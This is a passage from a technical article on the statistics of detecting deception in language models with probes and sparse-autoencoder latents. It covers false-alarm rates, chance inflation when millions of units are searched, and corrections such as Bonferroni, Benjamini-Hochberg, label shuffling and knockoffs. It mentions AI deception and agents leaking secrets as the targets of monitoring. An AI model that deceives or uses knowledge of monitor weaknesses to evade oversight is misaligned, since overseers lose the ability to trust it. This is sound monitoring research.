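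Partial AUROC uses a range of thresholds instead of one. It is the area under the ROC curve between a false positive rate of zero and a chosen limit. Dividing that area by the limit gives the average recall over the range. With a 1% limit, the average is 0.63 for the bell-curve unit with d′ = 3 and at most 0.19 for the falsification probe, although their full AUROCs are nearly equal (0.983 and 0.979).

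The table applies these scores to latents A and B. Latent A is always active, with d′ = 2.

| Score | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 64% | 30% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 37% | 30% |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 14% | 30% |
| Average recall up to 1% (partial AUROC) | 26% | 30% |

B has the higher recall at limits below about 0.6%. At a limit of 1%, A has the higher recall but B has the higher partial AUROC, because partial AUROC also counts the stricter thresholds. None of these values depends on the base rate, so researchers can measure them on an enriched set, although the base rate still matters when they choose the limit.

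Precision among the top k examples measures what a reviewer with time to read k transcripts would find. Unlike recall at a fixed rate, it depends heavily on the base rate and the size of the dataset. In a balanced set of 2,000 transcripts, the top 20 for A and for B would almost certainly all be positives, so both would get the same score. Among a million transcripts with 100 positives, the top 40 would contain two or three positives for A and about 30 for B.

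Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues reported the enrichment of latents in their neutrino model. Enrichment is the precision in the top 1% of activations divided by the base rate, π. If exactly 1% of events are in that group, enrichment equals the share of all positives found there, divided by 1%. The top 1% of events therefore contained about 19% of the positives for latent 261, which had an enrichment of 19, and about 7% for latent 195, which had an enrichment of 7.1. For the top 1%, enrichment cannot exceed 100 at any base rate. It also cannot exceed 1/π, which is only 2 on a balanced set, so values from datasets with different base rates are hard to compare.

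All of these scores work poorly on latents that are mostly zero. A latent with one fixed activation on 80% of positives and 2% of negatives has no threshold with a false positive rate of 1%. Its recall at that rate is zero if the software uses only real thresholds, and about 40% if the software draws a straight line between them. Similarly, if a latent is active on less than 1% of the data, the enrichment cutoff for the top 1% is zero, so the formula includes every example and gives an enrichment of 1. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues report an enrichment of 8.5 for a latent active on 0.7% of events, so their program must have handled ties differently. The problem did appear in another of their tests, where they tried to use latent 640 to select the 20% of events with the most accurate direction estimates. The latent is active on only 14% of events, so the cutoff was zero and the selection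 returned the whole sample.

### From tokens to whole transcripts

A false positive rate that looks tiny for a single token can be large for a transcript. If each honest token has a probability q of exceeding the threshold and the errors are independent, an honest transcript with n tokens triggers the alarm with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If false alarms occur independently on one in 10,000 tokens, the chance of at least one in a transcript is 2% for 200 tokens, 18% for 2,000 and 86% for 20,000. Keeping that chance at 1% for a 2,000-token transcript requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 200,000 tokens.

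Real errors usually cluster, so they affect fewer transcripts than independent errors would, but often not many fewer. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, used a probe before each model call to predict whether an agent was about to leak a secret that another agent kept requesting. At an error rate of 5% per call, independent errors would flag 69% of 23-call episodes. The probe flagged 59% of the episodes in which the agent never leaked. Raghav also used the training data to set a threshold for whole episodes, aiming to flag about 5% of those without a leak, but it flagged 29% of them in the test data.

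A similar problem arises in memory retrieval. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) tests systems that decide whether any stored item is relevant enough to bring up. A threshold that gave false alarms 5% of the time with 8 stored items gave them 87% of the time with 2,048. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been nearly 100%. Another system raised its threshold in proportion to √(2 ln 2N), where N is the number of items, which is roughly how the largest of N bell-curve values grows. Its false alarm rate was still 66%. From 8 to 2,048 items, the formula raises the threshold by a factor of 1.7, but the 95th percentile of the highest word-matching score rose fourfold. Latents that are usually zero and occasionally very active are unlikely to follow a bell curve either.

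Setting the threshold on whole transcripts is safer. Researchers can record a unit's maximum activation on each of many honest transcripts and set the threshold at, for example, the 99th percentile of those maxima. This accounts for clustering without assuming independence, but the transcripts have to be as long as those the alarm will monitor.

There is evidence that a high token threshold often preserves much of the signal. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied directions in activation space that represent concepts such as objects in pictures or emotions in text. In one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens belonging to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it, but most images with the concept had at least one token above that level. The second result alone proves little, because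 2% of tokens from images without the concept also exceed that level, so 100 such tokens, if independent, would have an 87% chance of including at least one that does.

The detection results are more convincing. Using only the highest-scoring tokens gave an F1 of 0.83 for objects in the COCO image collection, compared with 0.67 for an average over all tokens. For emotions in text, the scores were 0.45 and 0.28. Detection got worse when Goldberg and colleagues included more than the top 5% to 10% of activations on concept tokens. These results support trying a high threshold on the maximum, but it may not work for deception, which may be harder to locate in a few tokens than a car or a joyful phrase.

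### What zero false alarms can prove

If a unit gives no false alarms on n independent negatives, this shows only that its true false positive rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The limits given earlier for such units follow from this rule. A unit with a true false positive rate of f has probability (1 − f)ⁿ of giving no false alarms, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

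With 295 honest transcripts, the falsification test can at best show that a probe's false positive rate is below about 1%, so it could not confirm a rate of 0.1% however well the probe separated the examples. Showing that a rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 honest transcripts with no alarms, or about 47,000 with one. Counting turns instead of transcripts does not solve this, because turns from the same run are not independent. The 295 transcripts contain perhaps 4,700 turns, and treating them as independent would wrongly suggest a limit of 0.06%.

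The 3/n bound still holds if researchers set the threshold just above the highest negative, as long as they chose the unit beforehand, because the probability that more than a share f of future negatives will exceed the highest of n is also (1 − f)ⁿ. The bound fails if they use the same negatives to pick the unit, because a search for units with no false alarms will favor those that happened to give none on these negatives.

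### Tuning the threshold on the data that scores the unit

Choosing the best threshold for each unit also makes the unit look better than it is. At any threshold fixed beforehand, a null unit's recall minus its false positive rate is zero on average. If we try every threshold and keep the best one, the average is above zero. For n positives and n negatives without ties, it is

(4ⁿ/C(2n, n) − 1)/(2n)

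where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. This is 0.12 for 50 examples of each class and 0.04 for 500.

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens et al., 2026) uses a search of this kind to find SAE latents for concepts such as animals and countries. For each latent, it turns activations into flags at nine thresholds and calculates the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between flags and labels, at each threshold. It keeps the highest of the nine values as the latent's score, then selects the 16 highest-scoring latents. A dictionary of about 65,000 latents gives almost 590,000 combinations of latent and threshold. The benchmark then tests the selected latents by using them to steer new text, so the inflated scores don't enter its main results, but they can still affect which latents it selects.

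The inflation varies between units. Appapogu and colleagues place the thresholds at quantiles of each latent's activation. A latent that is always active can have nine different thresholds, giving it nine chances to match the labels by luck. If a latent is active on only 5% of examples, most of those quantiles are zero, which leaves it with one or two different thresholds. The search therefore tends to favor null units that are often active over those that are rarely active. AUROC and AP avoid this problem because they don't involve choosing a threshold, although the highest AUROC in a large search is still partly luck.

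Researchers can remove the bias by using different data for each step: choosing the unit, setting its threshold and measuring its error rates. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues chose their candidates on about 70,000 events and tested them on about 60,000 others, with no new selection or threshold tuning. The AUROC went from 0.913 to 0.911 for latent 640 and from 0.832 to 0.840 for latent 195, so selection had inflated neither by much. Deception datasets are often too small to divide this way. Splitting 37 positives into three parts leaves about 12 in each, and if a detector catches 6 of 12, its true recall could plausibly be from 25% to 75%.

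## How selective can a unit look by chance when millions are searched?

Suppose researchers test ten million null units, whose activations have no relation to the label, and keep every unit with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability that a null unit would score at least as high as the unit being tested. On average, 5% of null units pass, so the search returns about 500,000 false positives. Correlations between units don't change this average, but they make the count vary more between searches.

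In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in a version of BERT with random weights. When activations are averaged over each of 300 sentences from movie reviews, some of the layers' principal components correlate with the sentiment label at p < 0.05. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, warns of the same problem in SAEs. In a dictionary of 32,000 latents, a threshold of p < 0.05 would pass about 1,600 null latents.

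Researchers who read only the top of a list need to know the highest score a null unit reaches by chance, which they can't work out from the number of false finds alone. That score depends more on the number of positive examples than on the number of units searched.

### The chance spread of AUROC

For a null unit, each positive is equally likely to land anywhere among the negatives. If negatives are plentiful, the share of them that a positive outranks is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Such a number has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. AUROC is the average of these shares over the n₁ positives, so its variance is 1/(12n₁) and

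standard deviation of a null AUROC ≈ 1/√(12n₁)

This is 0.065 for 20 positives and 0.009 for 1,000. The full formula, which *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) gives for data without ties, also includes the number of negatives, n₀:

variance = (n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀)

With 20 positives and 20 negatives, the standard deviation is 0.092. Adding negatives alone cannot lower it below 0.065, but adding more of both can bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

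### The best of ten million

The highest of m independent draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks, gives a more precise version:

√(2 ln m) − (ln ln m + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln m)

where γ is about 0.577. The result is about 3.3 for 1,000 units and 5.3 for ten million. Searching 10,000 times as many units therefore raises the chance maximum by only about 60%, and fewer than three times as many positives would cancel the increase.

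The table shows the median, across searches, of the highest AUROC among independent null units when there are many negatives.

| Positives | 1,000 units | 100,000 units | 10 million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The bell curve slightly exaggerates the extremes when positives are few. It would give 0.84 instead of 0.82 for 20 positives and ten million units. The exact probability that a null unit reaches an AUROC of a is

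P(AUROC ≥ a) = (1/n₁!) × Σ (−1)^k C(n₁, k) (s − k)^n₁, with s = n₁(1 − a)

where the sum runs over whole numbers k from 0 up to s. For 20 positives and a = 0.82, the probability is 5.3 × 10⁻⁸, so ten million null units contain on average about half a unit that scores this high.

With 20 positives, about 300 of the ten million null units would have an AUROC above 0.75, and the twentieth best would score 0.78. A real unit with an AUROC of 0.75 would be hundreds of places down the list, so an analyst who read only the top 20 would miss it.

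Too few negatives make the problem worse. With only 20 negatives for the 20 positives, the typical maximum rises from 0.82 to 0.94. The *AgentDecept* test of falsification is a more realistic case, with 37 positives and 295 negatives. Searching ten million null units on those transcripts would typically give a best AUROC of about 0.76.

Real latents are correlated, and many are near-copies of one another. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves that the expected maximum of m bell-curve variables is at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations, even if they are correlated. Independent units come close to this limit when m is large, so the table is close to a worst case for dense latents. However, when one latent scores high by chance, its near-copies can score high too, and several similar finds may look like confirmation.

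Searching fewer units helps only modestly. Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, mainly because the statistical method needed more examples than latents. For independent null units, that cut would lower the highest score expected by chance from about 4.1 to about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean. Using slightly less than twice as many positive examples would lower the best chance AUROC by as much, without discarding the rarely active latents that a search for rare behavior may need. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the cut may miss rare but important features.

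### When a perfect score is not enough

With very few positives, even a unit that ranks every positive above every negative can fail a test for significance. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017) describes how to calculate exact probabilities by counting rankings. Three positives can occupy C(1003, 3) = 167,668,501 sets of places in a ranking with 1,000 negatives, and only one of these puts all three positives on top, so a perfect ranking has a p-value of about 6.0 × 10⁻⁹. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which for ten million units requires a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁹, so no unit in this search could pass.

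The perfect unit narrowly misses the threshold, and 61 more negatives would let it pass. A search of ten million null units would produce a perfect ranking only about 6% of the time. But with two positives, about 20 null units would rank them perfectly, and with one positive, about 10,000 would. No score can separate a real unit from these null units, because all of them tie with it at the maximum.

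### Latents that are almost always silent

Sparse latents need a separate calculation because their chance of looking selective depends on how often they are active. Suppose a null latent is active on exactly ten transcripts of a large balanced set. Each transcript has a 1/2 chance of being positive, so the chance that all ten are positive is 1/1,024. Among a million such latents, about 1,000 would be active only on positives. If the set has 1,000 positives, each of these latents has a recall of 1% and an AUROC of only 0.505, so it could top a list ranked by precision but not one ranked by AUROC. An analyst who read the ten transcripts on which it is active would find deception in all of them.

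At a base rate of one in 10,000, the same pattern is almost impossible by chance. A latent that activates three times has a probability of (1/10,000)³, or 10⁻¹², of activating only on positives by chance, so ten million such latents would produce a false find about once in 100,000 searches. The last column of the table below shows how many activations, all on positives, a latent needs to pass the Bonferroni threshold for ten million units.

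| Base rate | Chance that three activations are all on positives | Activations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 28 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 5 |
| 0.01% | 10⁻¹² | 3 |

Rarity therefore helps significance even though it hurts precision. When negatives vastly outnumber positives, a null unit is very unlikely to be active on a positive. Researchers who discard negatives to balance a dataset lose this evidence. The calculation assumes independent activations, so three positive transcripts from near-identical versions of one task are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

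A single AUROC cutoff for all units is also too strict for sparse latents, because ties pull their null scores toward 0.5. For example, a latent that is active on 20 of 100 positives and 1% of a very large set of negatives has an AUROC of 0.595, well below the 0.65 that the luckiest of ten million dense null units would reach. But by chance, a latent that is active on 1% of transcripts would be active on about one of the 100 positives, and the probability of 20 or more is about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰. Researchers who sort by AUROC and read the top would probably miss this latent, but they would keep it if they compared each latent with equally active null latents.

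### Mutual information under the null

Estimated MI has a convenient null distribution. Marinescu and Balcau (2025), in *On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence*, show that for N examples, 2N times the estimated MI in nats equals G², the statistic of a standard test of independence. For a null unit with B bins and two labels, G² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of B − 1 squared draws from a standard bell curve. Each squared draw averages 1, so

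average estimated MI of a null unit ≈ (B − 1)/(2N) nats

Among ten million null units, the highest estimated MI would typically be about 14.5/N nats with two bins and 25.5/N nats with ten, where N is the number of transcripts. With 10,000 transcripts, that is 0.0015 and 0.0026 nats. A dense latent can fill ten bins but an on/off latent fills only two, so ranking by raw MI tends to place null latents higher if they are active more often. Converting each MI to a p-value with its own degrees of freedom removes this bias as long as the chi-squared approximation holds.

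The approximation does not hold for small samples. For the ten-transcript toy list with two, three and six bins, the formula gives averages of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.36 bits, while the shuffled labels average 0.09, 0.20 and 0.53 bits. Marinescu and Balcau note that the approximation is often poor when the table of bins and labels has fewer than five examples per cell, and the toy list has at most 2.5.

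A large dataset can satisfy that rule and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a million transcripts include 100 positives, and a latent is active on only two transcripts, both positive. The table's four cells average 250,000 examples each. A null latent with two activations would produce this result with an exact probability of 9.9 × 10⁻⁹, which misses the Bonferroni threshold for ten million units. The chi-squared approximation gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, which passes. The average doesn't show that one cell has a tiny expected count: a null latent would be active on only 0.0002 positives in expectation.

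*Mutual information of Contingency Tables and Related Inequalities* (2014) reports that in some tables, mutual information follows the chi-squared distribution much more closely than Pearson's chi-squared statistic does. But Marinescu and Balcau say that practitioners usually prefer statistics like Pearson's because they work with smaller samples and sparser tables. For a latent with only a handful of activations, exact counting takes little computing time and makes the chi-squared approximation unnecessary.

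### Average precision and Cohen's d with few positives

With few positives, one that lands at the top by luck can dominate AP. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) works out the mean and variance of AP for random orderings. If a positive lands at rank i among N transcripts, the average precision at that point is

1/i + ((i − 1)/i) × (n₁ − 1)/(N − 1)

The second term is close to the base rate for lower ranks, but the first doesn't depend on the base rate. A positive at rank 1 has a precision of 1 whatever the base rate.

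Suppose there are 20 positives among 200,000 transcripts, a base rate of one in 10,000. About 1,000 of ten million null units would have a positive at rank 1 by chance, which would give each an AP of at least 1/20, or 0.05. The best null unit would typically reach about 0.06, which is 600 times the chance level. With 1,000 positives at the same base rate, the typical maximum falls to about 0.001. In this range, AP's chance maximum falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of positives, whereas the distance of AUROC's chance maximum from 0.5 falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

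Latents A and B from the earlier comparison show how this affects a search. A is always active, with d′ = 2, and B is active on 30% of positives and almost no negatives. The scores below assume 20 positives and a base rate of one in 10,000.

| Score | Latent A | Latent B | Typical best of 10 million dense null units |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| AP | 0.009 | 0.225 | 0.06 |

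A search by AUROC would find latent A but rank B below null units, and a search by AP would do the reverse. B needs more than about 100 positives to stand out from the null units on AUROC, and A needs about 140 to stand out on AP. With only 20 positives, researchers who want to find both kinds of latent have to run both searches, using a separate chance level for each score.

Cohen's d behaves much like AUROC for units with bell-shaped activations. Its chance spread is about 1/√n₁ when there are many negatives, so with 20 positives the best of ten million null units would have a d of about 1.2. Sparse latents can score far higher. In the same 200,000 transcripts, a latent that is active only on a single positive has a d of 23, because its activations on the negatives have no variance. Of a million null latents that are each active on one transcript, about 100 would get this score. Such a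 latent has an equally weighted d′ of only 0.32.

### Why a winner's score falls on new data

A measured score is a unit's true score plus luck. Units at the top of a list tend to have had good luck, and new data will not repeat it. Suppose the true AUROCs in a dictionary follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of τ, and measurement adds independent luck with a standard deviation of s. The expected AUROC on new data is then

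0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) × τ²/(τ² + s²)

If τ is 0.03 and there are 20 positives, s is 0.065 and the last factor is 0.18. A measured AUROC of 0.85 would fall to about 0.56. With 1,000 positives, the factor is 0.92 and a measured AUROC of 0.65 would fall only to 0.64. A real dictionary may instead contain a few strongly selective latents and many null ones. Some winners would then keep nearly all of their score and others would drop to 0.5, so researchers have to retest each winner.

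*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a related problem in brain imaging, where analyses that used the same data twice produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behavior. When researchers select brain regions for their high correlation and then report that correlation from the same data, the reported value is inflated by chance.

Luck can also decide the winner among a few candidates. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of one SAE design from three random seeds each and scored them on the measures in SAEBench. On several measures, including the accuracy of a single-latent probe, a different variant scored best for each seed. The best of four equally good candidates should score about one standard deviation above the average, so researchers who run such a comparison only once may choose a variant that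 scored best by chance.

Scores shrink little on retesting when the search has plenty of data, which explains why the two neutrino latents that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues retested kept their AUROC. Even if only 1% of the 70,000 events in the search had been positives, the chance spread of AUROC would have been 0.011. The best of 1,024 null latents would then have scored about 0.53 or 0.54, far below both retested latents.

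### Dictionary size and a rare concept

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much a larger dictionary inflates scores in image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched latents to concepts that people had labeled in photographs, such as a bird's bill shape or the presence of a giraffe. They treated each latent as on or off, picked the latent or group of up to three latents that best matched the labels for each concept, and scored each match by F1. As a control, they did the same with SAEs whose weights were random.

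The control's scores rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, for both image models and both photo collections. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the greater number of chances for a spurious match, and they subtract the control's score before comparing dictionaries of different sizes. After the subtraction, larger dictionaries did not always score higher. For bird attributes in one image model, two SAE designs peaked at 512 and 256 latents, while a third improved up to 2,048. The third design did worse at large sizes on a separate test, which used photographs edited to change only one attribute of the bird and checked whether the matched latents responded.

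Sampling luck probably explains only part of the control's rise. The random SAEs take the activations of trained image models as input, so their latents are random mixtures of real information about the photographs. Some mixtures will track a bird's color fairly well, and would still do so in new photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar problem with language models, in which a probe on a randomly initialized BERT predicted sentiment with nontrivial accuracy on held-out sentences. The p-values in this section compare a unit with pure chance, and a random latent can do better than that even though its SAE has learned nothing.

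A larger pool of candidates also may not contain the right one. Very few of the bird photographs showed purple underparts, and in a dictionary of 256 latents, none of the four photographs that most activated the matched latents showed them. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the SAE had too few examples to learn a latent for the concept. With so few labeled positives, a null latent could also have outscored a real one in the matching, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from this one example.

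## Which statistical corrections work at this scale, and what do they cost rare features?

A correction sets the cutoff a unit must pass before researchers count it as a discovery. The common corrections limit different kinds of error, and their effects on rarely active latents differ greatly.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of reporting even one null unit. With m units and an accepted risk α, a unit passes if its p-value is at most α/m. Each null unit then has at most an α/m chance of passing. There are at most m null units, so these chances sum to at most α, which limits the chance that any null unit passes, however the units are correlated. For ten million units and α = 0.05, the cutoff is 5 × 10⁻⁹. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same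 guarantee, but the cutoff barely loosens when few units pass. After 50 of ten million units have passed, the divisor is still 9,999,950.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of null units among those reported. Researchers choose a target rate q, sort the p-values of all m units from lowest to highest, and find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m. They then report the first k units. With ten million units, 50 reported units and q = 0.1, the cutoff is 50 × 0.1/10,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, a hundred times looser than Bonferroni's. On average, at most five null units pass this cutoff, which is 10% of the 50 reported.

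Software usually reports an adjusted value for each unit, often called a q-value, which is the lowest target at which that unit would still be a find:

q-value of the i-th unit = the smallest value of (m/j) × p_j over all j ≥ i

Here p_j is the j-th smallest p-value, and results above 1 count as 1. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) uses this formula and stresses that it controls the expected fraction of finds that are false, not the probability of making any false finds.

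The looser cutoff makes a modest difference for dense units. With 20 positives and many negatives, a unit needs an AUROC of about 0.84 to pass Bonferroni and about 0.80 to pass the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff for 50 finds. The previous section counted how many activations a sparse latent needs if it fires only on positives. The table adds the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff to that count.

| Base rate | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg, 50 finds |
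|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 21 |
| 1% | 5 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 3 | 2 |

The Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff depends on how many units pass. If only one passes, the cutoff is 10⁻⁸, close to Bonferroni's, so the procedure is little better than Bonferroni at finding a behavior that only one or two latents track. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which tests methods for auditing language models on data with planted effects, found that Holm flagged almost the same effects as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of its flags was correct.

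The guarantee also requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, doubts that this holds for SAE latents, whose test results may depend on each other in complicated ways. Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version keeps the guarantee under any dependence. It divides the cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of units tested. For ten million units the divisor is about 16.7, so the cutoff for 50 finds falls to 3 × 10⁻⁸. In the simulations of Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, the stricter version found far too little to compete with other methods.

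Candès and colleagues add that the ordinary version usually keeps the FDR below its target even with correlated tests, but that the share of false finds can vary widely between searches. For example, nine searches might return nothing while a tenth returns 100 near-copies of one null latent that passed by chance. The share of false finds then averages exactly 10% across the ten searches, even though every find is false.

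Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction in a search for hazardous features in RFdiffusion3, a model that designs proteins. They compared the model's activations on proteins linked to virulence, such as toxins, with those on harmless proteins of similar length. For each of 12,288 SAE latents, they averaged the activation over the protein, calculated the latent's AUROC and ran a Mann-Whitney test. At q = 0.05, about 70 latents passed in block 6 and about 340 in block 12, where the best AUROC was 0.819.

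A latent can pass this test while being only weakly selective. With 340 latents passing, the p-value cutoff is 0.0014. The paper describes 275 pairs of proteins, but its cross-validation folds add up to 275 individual proteins, and its q-values fit that smaller number. If about half of those proteins are hazardous, an AUROC of about 0.61 is enough to pass. On average, up to 17 of the 340 latents would be false positives.

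Related proteins are a more serious problem, because they are not independent examples. Yu and Olson trained a linear probe on all the latents in block 12, and its held-out AUROC fell from 0.877 when they split the proteins at random to 0.817 when they kept each family of related proteins on one side of the split. In block 6, it fell from 0.717 to 0.599. Yu and Olson describe this grouping only for the probes. If their tests of single latents treated every protein as independent, the q-values are too low.

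### Shuffling the labels of whole transcripts

Researchers can estimate the highest score expected by chance by shuffling the labels among the transcripts, recomputing every unit's score and recording the highest. After 1,000 shuffles, they use the 95th percentile of these maximums as the cutoff. The chance that any null unit tops the list with a score above the cutoff is then at most about 5%. This method limits the same error as Bonferroni, and it works for scores such as AP, whose chance distribution is hard to write down.

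Shuffling the labels keeps each transcript's activations together, so it preserves the correlations between units. Suppose ten million latents consist of 100,000 independent groups, each with 100 identical copies. With 20 positives, Bonferroni requires an AUROC of 0.84, while shuffling sets the cutoff near 0.80, the right value for 100,000 independent tests. *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments* (Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber, 2010) describes this method, developed by Westfall and Young, as typically the most powerful of the generally applicable ways to limit the chance of any false positive.

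The computation is manageable because AUROC depends only on the sum of the positives' ranks once the group sizes are fixed. With 20 positives, 1,000 shuffles of ten million units take about 2 × 10¹¹ additions. Estimating p-values as small as 5 × 10⁻⁹ separately for each unit would take at least 200 million shuffles.

Recording the best AUROC in each shuffle puts sparse latents at the same disadvantage as any single AUROC cutoff, because the best score nearly always comes from a dense unit. Researchers can avoid this by converting each unit's score to a p-value that accounts for the unit's activation rate, then recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle.

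Shuffling tokens instead of transcripts produces far too many false positives. With 20 positive and 20 negative transcripts of 2,000 tokens each, a null latent whose activation is steady within a transcript but differs between transcripts typically has an AUROC about 0.09 away from 0.5 by chance. Shuffling the 80,000 tokens as though they were independent gives a standard deviation of 0.002, so this chance deviation appears to be 45 standard deviations from 0.5.

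The same problem arises when several transcripts are variants of one scenario. If each scenario has both honest and deceptive runs, researchers can shuffle labels within it. If all runs of a scenario have the same label, they have to shuffle labels between whole scenarios, so having few scenarios limits the evidence. With six scenarios, three of them deceptive, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so no unit can have a p-value below 0.05.

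A team can also tolerate a few false finds. If it records the tenth-best score in each shuffle, the cutoff limits the chance of ten or more false finds. With 20 positives and ten million independent units, this lowers the required AUROC from 0.84 to 0.80. Carlson proves that a related resampling method works when latents far outnumber texts, in a setting with about 10,000 latents and a few hundred texts. The method can also limit the probability that the share of false finds exceeds a chosen value. For a team reporting a single search, this may be more useful than a limit on the average share. The proof applies to large samples and a small, fixed number of tolerated errors.

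### Searching one half and testing the other

In a two-stage design, researchers rank all units on half of the transcripts and test only the top 1,000 on the other half. This loosens the Bonferroni cutoff from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.05/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, but leaves only half of the positives for the test.

For dense units, the milder cutoff does not make up for the lost data. With 40 positives and many negatives, a unit needs an AUROC of about 0.75 to pass a single test on all the data. If the data is split in half, it needs about 0.73 on the first 20 positives to reach the top 1,000 and about 0.74 on the other 20 to pass the second stage. A unit with a true AUROC of 0.75 passes the single test about 48% of the time and both stages about 34% of the time.

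Splitting the data can hurt rare latents more. Suppose 40 of 400,000 transcripts are positive, and a latent is active on four transcripts, all positive. On the full data, its p-value is below 10⁻¹⁵, which passes any correction. If the data is split randomly into halves with 20 positives each, there is about a 40% chance that each half gets two of the four, and the latent then passes both stages easily. If the second half gets only one, the latent's p-value there is 10⁻⁴ and it fails. If the first half gets only one, the latent may tie with about a thousand null latents and miss the top 1,000.

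Splitting the data also lets researchers use any method in the first stage, including two scores side by side or a person's judgment, without invalidating the test. Scoring the chosen unit on the second half also avoids the upward bias that comes from picking the top scorer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, chose SAE latents on 7,063 prompts, applying Benjamini-Hochberg within each task, and used 1,755 other prompts to measure the effects of changing those latents. They caution that controlling selection errors does not test these effects.

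In their neutrino study, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues chose latents on one set of events and tested them on another, instead of using a formal correction. They fixed all their criteria before looking at the held-out events. They also reserved 2% of their million events for interventions.

With so many events and only 1,024 latents, chance findings were a minor risk, and the matched controls mattered more. Latent 751 had an AUROC of 0.631 for clean events, which fell to 0.550 once the team compared events with similar pulse counts, total light and direction. A shuffling test would not have caught this, because the latent's relation to the label was real but came from other properties of the events. Latent 640 kept an AUROC of 0.787 on held-out events after matching, down from 0.911, and latent 195 kept 0.854.

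Matching has limits too. The team could not match on the number of ordinary pulses for latent 195, because that number almost determines whether an event is clean or auxiliary, leaving no comparable pairs. A deception dataset in which every positive comes from role-play would have the same problem. Latent 640 also replicated better than latent 195 in the team's three retrained dictionaries. A counterpart to latent 640 appeared in all three and passed every control in two.

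### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a unit that serves as its control. Candès and colleagues build knockoffs from the activations alone, without the labels, so that swapping any set of units with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of activations unchanged. They then fit a model that predicts the label from the real units and the knockoffs together. Each unit gets the statistic

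W = |weight on the unit| − |weight on its knockoff|

For a null unit, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of units with W ≤ −t therefore indicates how many null units have W ≥ t. The procedure finds the smallest t for which

(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports the units with W ≥ t. This keeps the FDR at or below q for any pattern of correlation, provided the knockoffs satisfy the swap condition. The 1 in the numerator means that at q = 0.1 the procedure reports either at least ten units or none. A search for a behavior that only three latents track would probably return nothing, however strong the three are.

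Enkhbayar applied the method to one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled by sentiment. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of 32,768, drew their knockoffs from a multivariate normal distribution with the same estimated covariances, and got the weights from L1 regression. At q = 0.1, the procedure selected the 129 latents whose W was at least 0.158.

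Selecting latents by average activation removes the ones most needed in a search for rare behavior. The third-ranked latent in the study was active on 5.2% of sentences. Its activation averaged 0.161 across all sentences and about 3 across those where it was active. A latent active on 0.1% of sentences would need an activation of about 160 on those sentences to match that overall average. Enkhbayar also argues against simple activation-based filters because the selected latents vary widely in how often they are active.

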